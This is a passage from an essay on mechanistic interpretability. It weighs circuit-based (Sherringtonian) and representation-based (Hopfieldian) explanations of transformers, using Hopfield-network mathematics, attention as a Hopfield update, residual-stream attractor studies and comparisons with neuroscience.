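Normally the second layer adds nothing and the total is 3. Without the first layer, $a$ is 0 and the second layer adds 3, so the total is unchanged. Removing only the second layer also leaves the total unchanged. Someone who removed one layer at a time would conclude that neither matters, but removing both reduces the total to zero. A diagram with two nodes and one inhibitory connection explains this.

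Researchers have found backups of this kind in a circuit that Zou and colleagues cite, which works out who receives something in a sentence. When researchers disable the attention heads that normally supply the name, other heads take over. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found this kind of self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. Part of it came from small sets of neurons, and part from the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream and so boosts the remaining contributions when one is missing.

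Redundancy makes circuits harder to find, because removing one part at a time can hide what that part does. It also counts against any account on which each function depends on a single indispensable component, but Sherringtonians do not have to hold that account. The connections between components remain relevant even when some components have backups.

How robust a model seems also depends on what the researchers measure. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues disabled the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that best relayed the contents of the J-space. The model's top prediction for the next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they disabled the same number of random heads. In another test, they inserted a concept into the model's activity while it read a prompt, then asked the model whether it had detected one. It named the concept in 54% of trials with the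 heads working and in 9% with them disabled.

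## Does the Hopfield account of attention make transformers Hopfieldian?

In 2020 *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* showed that, under certain conditions, attention has the same formula as one update of a modern Hopfield network. Despite the shared name, this does not establish that the Hopfieldian view suits transformers. A Hopfield network can have a Sherringtonian explanation too, and it is unclear whether a whole transformer has the attractors that give Hopfield's network its memory.

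### The 1982 network

Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, describe the original network with $N$ units, each of which is either firing (+1) or silent (−1). To store a set of patterns, one sets the weight between units $i$ and $j$ to

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_\mu x_{\mu i}\,x_{\mu j}$$

where $x_{\mu i}$ is the value of unit $i$ in pattern $\mu$. Two units that mostly agree across the patterns excite each other, and two that mostly disagree inhibit each other. The weights are symmetric, so unit $i$ affects unit $j$ exactly as $j$ affects $i$. At each step the network picks a unit at random, adds up its weighted input from the others, and sets it to the sign of the total:

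$$\xi_i \leftarrow \text{sign}\Big(\sum_{j \neq i} W_{ij}\,\xi_j\Big)$$

Suppose a network of eight units stores two patterns and starts from a copy of pattern A with an error in unit 1:

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| Pattern B | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| Starting state | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |

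Unit 1 has a weight of 0.25 from unit 2 and −0.25 from units 7 and 8. Its other weights are zero because the two patterns' contributions cancel. Its total input is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, so it switches to +1 and the network has recovered pattern A. None of the other units would change if updated first.

The network always settles because each state has an energy that no update can raise:

$$E = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} W_{ij}\,\xi_i\,\xi_j$$

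The part of this sum that involves unit $i$ equals $-\xi_i$ times the unit's total input. It is lowest when the unit and its input have the same sign, which the update ensures. In the example, the energy falls from −1.5 to −3. The number of states is finite, so the energy cannot keep falling, and the state where it stops is an attractor. Some attractors are unwanted, such as mixtures of three stored patterns.

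Storing too many patterns destroys the memory. When the state equals one stored pattern, each unit's input is the correct value, 1 or −1, plus interference from the other patterns. For $P$ random patterns stored in $N$ units, this interference has a typical size of $\sqrt{P/N}$. It flips a unit if it opposes the correct value and is larger than 1. With 1,000 units and 50 patterns, the typical size is 0.22, so units very rarely flip. With 300 patterns it is 0.55, so about 3% of the units flip immediately, and their errors add to the interference in the rest. If small errors are acceptable, the limit is about 0.138 patterns per unit, or 138 patterns for 1,000 units.

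### Steeper energies

Apart from constants, the energy above is minus the sum of the squared dot products between the state and each pattern. Modern Hopfield networks replace the square with a function that grows faster. Suppose 100 units match one pattern completely, for a dot product of 100, and have a dot product of 10 with each of the others, which is typical for random patterns:

| Function | Matching pattern | Each other pattern | Number of others that equal the match |
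|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Cube | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Exponential | $e^{100}$ | $e^{10}$ | About $10^{39}$ |

The steeper the function, the more other patterns it takes to outweigh the right one. In 2016 Krotov and Hopfield found that with the $n$-th power, capacity grows in proportion to $N^{n-1}$. In 2017 Demircigil and colleagues used the exponential and reached $2^{N/2}$, which is about $10^{15}$ patterns for 100 units. At that capacity every pattern is stable, but the surrounding region from which the network can recover it shrinks to nothing, so the network can store more patterns than it can usefully recover from corrupted versions.

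### The update that matches attention

These networks still had units with only two values. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* allowed the state $\xi$ and the patterns $x_i$ to be any vectors. Leaving out constants, the energy is

$$E = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_i e^{\beta\,x_i\cdot\xi} + \frac{1}{2}\,\xi\cdot\xi$$

The first term is low when the state lines up with a pattern, and the second stops the state from growing without limit. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the network favours the best match. The slope of this energy is $\xi - Xp$, where the columns of $X$ are the patterns and

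$$p_i = \frac{e^{\beta\,x_i\cdot\xi}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\,x_j\cdot\xi}}$$

This function, the softmax, turns the dot products into positive weights that add up to 1. Subtracting the whole slope from the state gives the update:

$$\xi' = \xi - (\xi - Xp) = X\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^T\xi)$$

This step never raises the energy, although a full step downhill could easily overshoot in general. The first term of the energy is concave, so it never rises above its tangent at the current state. Replacing the term with that tangent gives a bowl-shaped function that equals the energy at the current state and is never below it elsewhere. This function has its minimum at $Xp$, so the energy at $Xp$ cannot be higher than at the current state.

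Each part of the update corresponds to a part of an attention head:

| Hopfield network | Attention head |
|---|---|
| State $\xi$ | Query at the current position |
| Stored patterns, the columns of $X$ | Keys at the positions the head can see |
| $\beta$ | $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key |
| Softmax weights $p$ | How strongly the head attends to each position |
| Weighted sum of the patterns | Weighted sum of the values |

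For the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the query (0.8, 0.3), the dot products are 0.8, 0.3 and −0.8. At $\beta = 8$ the weights are about 0.98, 0.02 and 0, and the result is (0.98, 0.02). The network has retrieved the first pattern almost exactly, and a second step would bring the result closer. At $\beta = 1$ the weights are about 0.55, 0.34 and 0.11, and the result is (0.44, 0.34), a blend of all three patterns. Both cases can occur in a transformer even though $1/\sqrt{d}$ is fixed, because training can make the queries and keys longer, which has the same effect as raising $\beta$.

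Even at $\beta = 8$, the state settles at about (0.9997, 0.0003), not exactly (1, 0). *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) treats this inexactness and the tendency to settle in blends of patterns as drawbacks of the softmax, and describes related networks that retrieve patterns exactly.

### Where the match stops

A Hopfield network repeats its update until it settles, whereas an attention head applies it once. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* shows that if a pattern is well separated from the others, one step lands very close to the fixed point, with an error that shrinks exponentially as the separation grows. In the example, this holds at $\beta = 8$ but not at $\beta = 1$, where repeating the update takes the state from (0.44, 0.34) to (0.25, 0.39) and eventually to (0, 0.44). Every other query ends up at the same point, so the final state contains no information about the query.

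The last row of the table omits a larger difference. A Hopfield network compares its state with patterns and returns a sum of those same patterns, whereas an attention head compares the query with keys but returns a sum of values. The head computes keys and values with separate learned matrices. According to *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025), the Hopfield update reproduces single-head attention when these projection matrices are identity matrices, which leave every vector unchanged.

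Suppose the three keys are the patterns above, but the first key has the value (0, 1) and the second has the value (1, 0). At $\beta = 8$, the query (0.8, 0.3) picks out the first key, and the head returns roughly (0, 1). Used as the next query, this picks out the second key and returns roughly (1, 0), which picks out the first key again. The state alternates between the two indefinitely. The softmax weights at each step are still those of a Hopfield update, but the network is no longer guaranteed to settle.

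The stored patterns also change with every prompt, since the keys come from its tokens. A lasting memory, such as the capital of France, has to be in the model's weights. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI models, describes research that finds associations stored there as products of pairs of vectors. This is closer than attention is to the 1982 network, which keeps its memories in a weight matrix built from such products.

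### When trained attention retrieves

The mathematics allows a head to retrieve one pattern or blend many, so finding out which happens in practice requires examining trained heads. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* examined BERT, an early transformer language model, by counting how many of the largest attention weights are needed to reach a total of 0.9. In the example above, one weight is enough at $\beta = 8$, but all three are needed at $\beta = 1$. In BERT's lower layers, many heads typically needed more than half of the tokens. Most heads in the last layers needed between 1/32 and 1/8 of them, which is 16 to 64 tokens in a text of 512.

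The paper says the heads are mostly in "metastable states", fixed points that average over several similar patterns. The counts are better evidence of averaging than of fixed points, because they come from a single step. A state that is a broad average after one step can still change with further steps, as the blend at $\beta = 1$ illustrates.

Averaging can be the best thing for an attention head to do. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, trained a single attention layer to remove noise from a vector. Each prompt contained 500 clean vectors from one source and another vector from the same source with random noise added. The layer had to estimate that last vector's original value. The source was a flat subspace, a sphere or a set of clusters, and it changed with every prompt, so the layer could not memorise it.

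For vectors of equal length, they proved that with enough clean examples the ideal estimate is the Hopfield update, with $\beta$ equal to one divided by the noise variance. If the query in the example is one of the three patterns, each equally likely, plus noise, then $\beta = 8$ corresponds to a variance of 0.125. With so little noise, the query (0.8, 0.3) almost certainly started as (1, 0). At $\beta = 1$ the variance is 1, so the query could have come from any of the three, and the blend (0.44, 0.34) has the lowest expected squared error.

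Training brought the layer close to this ideal. Its projection matrices were each nearly a constant times the identity, so keys and values were nearly the same up to scale. For flat subspaces, the product of the two constants was 0.327, compared with a predicted 1/3. Smart and colleagues showed that such a layer starts from the noisy vector and takes one step down an energy function set by the prompt. This single step gave better estimates than retrieving one of the clean vectors exactly, and repeating it could make them worse.

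This is good evidence that training can produce the Hopfield update. It also makes attractors less important, because the layer performs best when it stops before reaching one. The experiments were deliberately simple, with one layer, one head and vectors of 16 entries, and Smart and colleagues leave open whether deeper transformers perform several of these updates in sequence.

*Phase Transitions in Learning Driven by Extremal Data* (2026) considers a classifier that must detect one relevant item among a huge number of background items. The weight attention gives to that item depends on the strength of the signal relative to the noise, much as recall does in a Hopfield network. But the paper distinguishes the classifier from retrieval, by which it means repeating the update until the state converges close to a stored pattern. The classifier uses only one step and reduces the result to a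 single number.

Other researchers have changed the transformer to bring it closer to a Hopfield network. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) treats ordinary attention as a limiting case of a more general network with a hidden state. Restoring the hidden state, so that layers share information about their attention scores, improved performance on language and image tasks. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes an "Energy Transformer", whose block is redesigned to descend a single energy function. An ordinary transformer is not guaranteed to do this, because each layer has its own weights and an MLP acts between attention steps.

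### Do the layers pull activity towards attractors?

A transformer could still have attractors that do not come from attention alone. If we treat its layers as steps in time, the residual stream follows a path, and an experimenter can push it off that path to see whether it returns. Fernando and Guitchounts did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), citing Barack and Krakauer among the neuroscientists who inspired the approach. They laid a grid of points over the plane defined by the first two principal components of the model's activity, then moved the residual stream to each point at one of several layers.

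The state recovered best from pushes at layers 7, 15 and 23 of the model's 32. Pushes at layer 0 often left it far from its usual path, and pushes at layer 31 did so even more. The abstract places the attractor-like behaviour in the "lower layers", but these results fit the middle layers better. The failure at layer 31 provides little evidence about attractors, because the state has almost no layers left in which to recover.

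Fernando and Guitchounts caution that such large jumps may not reflect how the model responds to subtler changes. Each jump set two coordinates of the state to chosen values and the rest to their averages, and they tracked the recovery for only one prompt. A return to the usual path in two dimensions is therefore weak evidence of memory. Hopfield's network is a memory because different patterns have different attractors. A path shared by all prompts would not distinguish one prompt from another.

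Later studies also found recovery. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), researchers took a narrow part of the stream closely tied to the model's prediction and turned it almost completely away from its original direction at an early layer. By the second-to-last layer, the angle was back to within 2° in all seven models of the standard design. Recovery was weaker in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP parameters. On a more varied set of prompts, one of these was still off by up to about 30°.

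The angle between two states can shrink even if nothing corrects the error. Suppose a push moves the state from (10, 0) to (10, 5), an angle of 27°. If later layers add (90, 0) to both the original and the pushed state, they become (100, 0) and (100, 5), and the angle falls to 3° although the states are as far apart as before. This could happen in a transformer, because activity in the residual stream grows from layer to layer. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) offers better evidence of correction. It also measured how much of the disturbance remained along a vector added to the stream, and found that this amount decayed exponentially over the following layers.

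Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, make a claim closer to Hopfield's memory. They argue that layers act as contractions, which bring states closer together, and that each concept has its own attractor. They start from the observation that prompts with related meanings often produce similar activity at particular layers, even when their wording differs. They used the proposed attractors for tasks including translation and reducing hallucinations, and matched or beat specialised methods. But any function that gives the same output for many inputs would also make related prompts converge. Establishing an attractor would require pushing the state away from a concept and seeing it return to that concept rather than to another.

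A second study by Fernando and Guitchounts, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), gives a reason to doubt that transformers contract in every direction. They calculated how each layer of three models changes a very small push to the residual stream. Across all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the effects of such pushes were concentrated in about seven of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. The figure was about six for a Gemma model and 42 for OLMo 3 7B. Before training, OLMo's was about 326, so the narrowing is largely learned.

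At a stable fixed point, small pushes in every direction eventually die out. Every layer stretched activity in some directions, so the narrowing does not by itself show an attractor. Suppose each layer halves a push in one direction and multiplies a push in another by 1.2. After 20 layers, the first push has shrunk to about a millionth of its size and the second has grown 38 times. Almost all of the remaining effect lies along one line, yet the state is moving away from where it would have been without the pushes.

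In their calculation, Fernando and Guitchounts passed each token's activity through the layers on its own, with no other tokens to attend to. An attention head with only one key gives it a weight of 1 whatever the query is, so there is nothing to retrieve. Their results therefore describe how the rest of the layer responds to a disturbance, but don't cover the retrieval operation that the Hopfield account is about.

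Attractors may also appear when a model repeatedly reads back the text it writes, since this applies the same model over and over. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports signs of chaos in the internal activity of language models, meaning that small differences grow until the paths diverge. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) reviews studies in which repeated generation converged, cycled or diverged. It notes that the loop includes both the model and the rule for updating the text. Changing that rule could therefore remove an attractor even if the model's weights stayed the same.

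### Two descriptions of one network

Even if future experiments found attractors in transformers, with a separate one for each concept, the Hopfieldian view would still need an argument. It is a claim about which facts explain cognition, and Hopfield's own network does not establish which facts do. Zou and colleagues distinguish the view from the networks and do not use the match with attention to support the view.

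The 1982 update can be written without mentioning any connection. Let $m_\mu$ be the overlap between the state and pattern $\mu$, which is their dot product divided by $N$. Ignoring each unit's small effect on itself, the rule becomes

$$\xi_i \leftarrow \text{sign}\Big(\sum_\mu x_{\mu i}\,m_\mu\Big)$$

In the eight-unit example, the starting state has an overlap of 0.75 with pattern A and −0.25 with pattern B, and it moves to A because that overlap is larger. In terms of connections, unit 1 switches on because unit 2 excites it and the two units that inhibit it are silent. Both explanations are correct. Yampolskaya and Mehta consider the space of patterns the natural one for understanding the dynamics. It is also more compact, since a network of 1,000 units with 50 memories has 50 overlaps but 499,500 pairs of units.

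The shorter description relies on the storage rule having set the connections. If someone reversed the signs of the weights between unit 1 and units 7 and 8, the total input to unit 1 would be 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, and unit 1 would keep its error. The starting overlaps would not change, so an explanation based on them would wrongly predict that the network recovers pattern A.

The continuous version can also be treated as a circuit in which each stored pattern is a hidden unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are the pattern's entries. The hidden units compete through the softmax, and in the example with three patterns the first unit has an activity of 0.98. A Sherringtonian could draw this circuit with three nodes and a few arrows. For an attention head, the diagram would have to be redrawn for every prompt, because the stored patterns are computed from the prompt.

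The match between Hopfield networks and attention also doesn't make a transformer more like a brain. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* classes the Hopfield reading of attention as a "functional analogy" to associative memory in the cortex, meaning that attention and cortical memory do a similar job but share no known biological mechanism.

The absence of attractors would not count heavily against the Hopfieldian view either. Basins of attraction are only part of Barack and Krakauer's account, which also includes transformations between spaces. The rotation that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to break lines is one such transformation, and it does not depend on the state settling into an attractor.

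## Which differences between transformers and brains weaken the analogy?

Zou and colleagues argued that the Hopfieldian view has done better at explaining complex cognition in brains, so research on AI transparency should centre on representations. This inference depends on transformers resembling brains in the relevant ways. Only some of the differences between them count against the Hopfieldian view. Others weaken Barack and Krakauer's case against the Sherringtonian view.

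### What researchers can measure

Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who studies the internals of artificial networks, lists his advantages over neuroscientists in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He can record how every neuron in a network responds to millions of inputs, without noise, and return to the same neurons later. He also knows the strength of every connection, whereas a map of a brain's wiring may not show which connections excite and which inhibit. He can switch off or edit any part of the network, and colleagues elsewhere can examine an identical copy. These advantages require access to the model's weights, which companies often keep private.

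Neuroscientists usually record a small sample of neurons and rarely know how they are connected. In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) calculated that, at the rate of progress at the time, it would take over a century to be able to record all the neurons in a typical mammalian circuit for complex behaviour. Progress has since sped up. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging.

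### Why a sample of neurons can be enough

A small sample can still reveal the geometry of a population's activity. Suppose that when a population of 10,000 neurons moves from one state to another, half of the neurons change their firing rate by 1 spike per second and the other half by 3. The distance between the states is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is √50,000, or about 224. A random sample of 100 neurons gives about √500, or 22.4. Multiplying by 10 to correct for the sample's size gives an estimate of about 224, with a typical error of about 4%.

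The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma extends this idea to many states at once. It concerns random projections, in which each measurement is a random weighted sum of all the neurons. In one standard version, a random projection can keep every squared distance among $n$ states within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its true value if the number of measurements $m$ satisfies

$$m \ge \frac{4\ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3}$$

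Keeping the error in every distance between states to at most 20% requires about 1,600 measurements for 1,000 states and about 3,200 for a million. The number of neurons does not appear in the formula, so about 1,600 measurements would be enough for 1,000 states of a population of any size. The requirement grows slowly with the number of states, $n$, because the chance of a large error in any one distance falls exponentially with the number of measurements, $m$, while the number of pairs of states grows only as $n^2$.

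But an electrode records particular neurons, not random sums of all of them. If the two states differ by 50 spikes per second in only 20 neurons, the distance is still 224, but about 82% of samples of 100 neurons would include none of the 20 and show no difference. If a sample included exactly one, the estimated distance would be 500. Gao and Ganguli therefore assume that the neural manifold is randomly oriented relative to the axes of single neurons. Under this assumption, the number of neurons needed grows with the logarithm of the task's complexity, which is roughly the number of activity patterns that could appear during the task. A task with 10,000 possible patterns would need only twice as many neurons as one with 100. They confirmed the logarithmic relationship in recordings from monkeys reaching in eight directions.

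The same mathematics explains why, as Barack and Krakauer point out, a different sample of neurons should give the same trajectory. They use this to illustrate the idea that cognition lies above the level of particular neurons and connections. But getting the same trajectory from different samples requires only that the differences between states be spread across many neurons. That could be true of a network even if its behaviour depended on the exact strength of every connection.

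### What changes with full access

A random 1% of a brain's neurons can preserve the distances between patterns of population activity to within a few per cent, but it includes both ends of only one connection in 10,000. This gives neuroscientists a practical reason to study population activity rather than wiring, but that reason doesn't apply to transformers, where researchers can read every activation and weight. This difference also weakens Zou and colleagues' argument. Circuit explanations of complex cognition may have struggled in neuroscience partly because the wiring was unknown, so their record there is a poor guide to how well they will work in AI.

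Inferring a network's wiring from the shape of its sampled activity is also risky. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman, 2026) models a network with random connections, steady outside inputs and a limited recording time. The network's activity had about as many dimensions as recordings from monkeys' motor cortex. A reach lasts about a second and cortical activity stays correlated for about a tenth of a second, so a recording of one reach contains only about ten independent snapshots. Ten snapshots can't reveal many dimensions, whatever the wiring. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing how the activity is oriented in state space across behavioural contexts, which can be more sensitive to the network's structure. With a transformer, a researcher can run far more inputs and check the weights directly.

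There are also reasons to study populations even when every neuron is accessible. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) reports that in AlexNet, an image classifier, principal components were significantly easier to interpret than single neurons and strongly affected what the network did. The researchers had access to every neuron, so a shortage of data does not explain this result.

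Full access does not guarantee understanding either. In 2015, Gao and Ganguli noted that researchers knew every connection, every activation and the whole training history of deep networks, yet a meaningful understanding of how they worked "still eludes us". In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's parameters to a compiled computer program. The compiled file contains everything needed to run the program, but a reader still has to work out what its variables are.

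### Time and feedback

A transformer passes each token through its layers once, without sending anything back to earlier layers. Each layer's attention can read earlier tokens' states, but only as they were when they entered that layer. In a model with 32 layers, what layer 20 computes about the fifth token can affect layers 21 to 32 at the sixth token. That result can reach the first 20 layers only by influencing a token the model writes, which then becomes part of the input. If the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, while the residual stream contains thousands of numbers.

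Neurons in the cortex affect their own later activity through loops. Mineault and colleagues warn that some of neuroscience's most powerful methods are meant for recurrent systems like this and have no clear counterpart in many AI systems. They add that transformers lack a natural "state-space interpretation", meaning a description in which one state carries forward through time. The residual stream still has a state space in another sense, with one axis for each of its entries.

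Each layer of a transformer normally has its own weights, which weakens Hopfieldian explanations that rely on attractors. An attractor explains recall only if the same rule acts on the state repeatedly, but in a transformer, layer 11 can push the state away from the point that layer 10 pushed it towards. Explanations based on transformations between spaces are less affected because they don't require repetition. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's attention heads can rotate the representation of a character count and compare it with the line width in a single step.

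Memory can also work differently in transformers and brains. A monkey that has to remember two objects during a delay needs some change in its brain that lasts through the delay. A transformer can instead retrieve information from the keys and values of earlier tokens, which do not change. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's blog post, discusses an Anthropic study in which a language model mainly represented the emotion relevant to the current token. The study found no evidence of an emotional state held in persistent activity, although the model could keep track of characters' emotions. A researcher who assumed that memory requires persistent activity might miss how the model does this.

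The lack of feedback within a transformer's forward pass makes Sherringtonian explanations easier. Suppose two neurons excite each other with a weight of 0.5, and the first receives a steady input of 1. Part of the first neuron's output keeps returning through the second, so its activity settles at 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + …, or about 1.33. The effect of either connection then depends on the other. In one forward pass of a transformer, every path ends at the output, so an attribution graph can add up direct effects without following loops.

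Mineault and colleagues suggest applying the methods for recurrent systems to AI models that carry a running state from one token to the next. The analogy with the cortex would be closer for these models, at least with respect to time.

### Which axes mean something?

Each axis of a brain's state space belongs to a physical cell, but the entries of the residual stream have no special meaning by design. Suppose part of a model reads the state (3, 1) with weights of 2 and −1, which gives 6 − 1 = 5. A quarter turn changes the state to (−1, 3) and the weights to (1, 2), and the result is still −1 + 6 = 5. One could rotate the whole residual stream this way and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the model's output. (This ignores some details of the normalisation step, and training may still make certain entries special.)

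MLP neurons are different because each one applies a non-linear function to its own input. If the function replaces negative numbers with zero, the inputs (3, −1) become (3, 0). Rotating the inputs a quarter turn before applying the function gives (1, 3), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). The rotation changes the result, so the axes of the MLP neurons matter.

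A Sherringtonian therefore can't use the entries of the residual stream as nodes the way a neuroscientist uses cells. MLP neurons are better candidates, but many respond to several unrelated things because of superposition. Mineault and colleagues cite estimates that between 0% and 35% of the units in language models respond to only one concept, depending on the model and the criterion.

Hopfieldians can work with directions instead of entries, but they have to be careful about which distances matter. In the basic form of attention, a query of (1, 1) and a key of (2, 3) have a match score of 5. Making the first entry of every query ten times smaller and the first entry of every key ten times larger changes this query to (0.1, 1) and this key to (20, 3), but the score is still 5. The distances between keys change greatly, but the model behaves as before. A plot of the keys alone could therefore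 show clusters that make no difference to attention.

Neuroscientists also lack a single correct space in which to compare patterns of neural activity, as Poldrack (2020) notes in *The physics of representation*. With a transformer, researchers can at least check how later parts of the model use the distance between two activity patterns.

### Connections that change with the input

Barack and Krakauer considered circuits too limited partly because nobody had described a way to compute by quickly reconfiguring connections, which left all the computation to operations inside the nodes. Attention seems to be a counterexample because it appears to reconfigure connections in this way. They were writing about brains and did not discuss attention, so this is an inference they might not accept.

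Suppose an attention head compares the query at one position with the keys at two earlier positions. If the scores are 4 and 0, the softmax gives the positions weights of 0.98 and 0.02. In another prompt, the scores might be 0 and 4, and the weights would be reversed. If $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the effective connection from $j$ to $i$ is

$$C_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,W$$

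where $W$ is the head's learned matrix for passing information on. The matrix stays the same, but $\alpha_{ij}$ changes with every input. The connection from the first position is therefore about 55 times as strong in the first prompt as in the second.

Connections that change with the input could also record who does what in a sentence. Separate nodes for "dog", "bites" and "man" would all be active for both "the dog bites the man" and "the man bites the dog". But an attention head that linked each verb to the nearest noun before it would show who does the biting, because it would connect "bites" to "dog" in the first sentence and to "man" in the second.

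Barack and Krakauer could reply that the learned matrices never change during a forward pass, and that an attention head is just a node with a complicated internal operation. But then the operations inside nodes are less limited than they assumed, since a head can select where to read from by comparing signals from many positions. Either way, their argument against the Sherringtonian view is weaker for transformers than for brains. The difference may be one of degree, because synapses in the brain can also change strength over short periods.

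Attention also makes it harder to tell whether connections or neural spaces are the more basic explanation. In Barack and Krakauer's account, the connections help explain why a neural space has its properties. In an attention head, the positions of the query and keys in their space determine the effective connections, which then determine the next state. The learned weights explain both the positions and the connections. A Sherringtonian can start with the connections for a particular prompt and a Hopfieldian with the geometry that produced them, but neither description is clearly more basic. The effective connections also change with the prompt, so a diagram of them for one prompt may not apply to the next.

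### Noise, cell types, distance and shared weights

Cortical neurons are noisy. If each neuron's firing rate is typically off by 10 spikes per second, and the errors are independent, the average of 100 neurons is typically off by only 1. This is a good reason to expect brains to spread a signal across a population. It doesn't apply to transformers, where the same input normally produces the same activations, although superposition is another reason to expect population codes there.

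Brains also have many cell types, which can help researchers find circuits. In the fly's compass, the different roles of E-PG and P-EN neurons made the mechanism easier to identify. The neurons in a transformer's MLP layer all have the same basic form, and a single neuron can push some outputs up and others down. Sherringtonian researchers therefore lose one of their best clues and have to infer each neuron's role from its weights and responses.

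Transformers also lack the clues that location provides in brains. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability*, a forum post, argues that brains keep computations concentrated in space and time because long or widespread ones use more energy. Mineault and colleagues add that neurons with similar tuning often lie close together, which may make brains easier to interpret. In a transformer, every MLP neuron can take input from the whole residual stream at its position, and reordering the neurons in a layer along with their weights does not change the layer's output. A circuit could therefore involve neurons scattered across a layer. A method for finding local circuits in brains is less likely to work unchanged in a transformer as a result, though the circuits may still exist.

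Weight sharing makes a Sherringtonian, neuron-by-neuron explanation more practical in artificial networks than in brains. Some image networks apply copies of the same neuron to different parts of the picture. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* compares the roughly 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex with about 1,000 distinct neurons for early vision in one such network, few enough to study individually. A transformer similarly reuses its weights at every token position. Given a 2,000-token prompt, it applies each MLP neuron 2,000 times, but a researcher has only one set of weights to explain.

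### The case for borrowing from neuroscience

Brains and AI models may need similar representations because they deal with the same world. Poldrack illustrates this with a greyscale photograph of his cat. The photograph has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible shades, so there are far more possible images than atoms in the universe. No system could learn a separate response to each one. To recognise a cat in a new picture, a system has to use regularities in the world, such as the way edges form objects. Poldrack argues that any system that behaves intelligently must therefore have representations that reflect the structure of the world.

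There is also evidence that artificial networks resemble brains in some ways. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on*, Olah describes different artificial networks that learned the same features, including some simple visual features that resemble ones neuroscientists have found in brains. His team also found "multimodal neurons", which researchers had previously seen only in humans. These similarities support borrowing from neuroscience, but they don't favour the Hopfieldian view in particular, because some of the best examples are single neurons.

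Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, argue that AI interpretability and cognitive neuroscience face much the same problems and differ, in principle, only at the implementational level. That may justify borrowing methods and warnings from neuroscience. It gives less support to Zou and colleagues' argument, because the dispute between the Hopfieldian and Sherringtonian views is partly about whether implementation details belong in an explanation of cognition.

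Vilas and colleagues draw lessons that favour neither view. One is that finding where something happens does not explain how. Researchers had located parts of a language model that carry factual information, but changing those parts did not reliably edit the facts. Neuroscientists learned a similar lesson from projects to map the brain's connections, which produced fewer explanations of cognition than promised. Vilas and colleagues also recommend asking how likely a method is to reveal that a proposed mechanism is absent. For example, a researcher who claims to have found a learned representation should check that the same analysis does not find it in an untrained model.

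They cite Barack and Krakauer to argue that the choice of level of abstraction matters, but they do not conclude that researchers should always choose populations. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) also cites Barack and Krakauer, and recommends studying behaviour, connections, population codes and single neurons together.

Mineault and colleagues are optimistic about borrowing from neuroscience, but they suggest that AI researchers may already have adopted many of its insights. They recommend methods that AI researchers have rarely tried, including some from research on wiring maps. They also equate the Sherringtonian view with studying single neurons and treat research on connections as a separate approach, whereas Barack and Krakauer put connections at the centre of the Sherringtonian view.

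At the 2026 Cosyne conference on computational neuroscience, Olah asked neuroscientists to help study language models. The talk was not published, but according to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, he argued that language models are easier to study than brains, so researchers who can't understand the models probably can't understand brains either. The post accepts this but argues that artificial networks differ from brains in fundamental ways, and that many neuroscientists want to understand animals rather than intelligence in general. Even so, neuroscientists could use transformers to test their methods. If a method misidentifies a mechanism in a transformer, where researchers can check every connection, they have reason to distrust it in a brain, where they usually can't.
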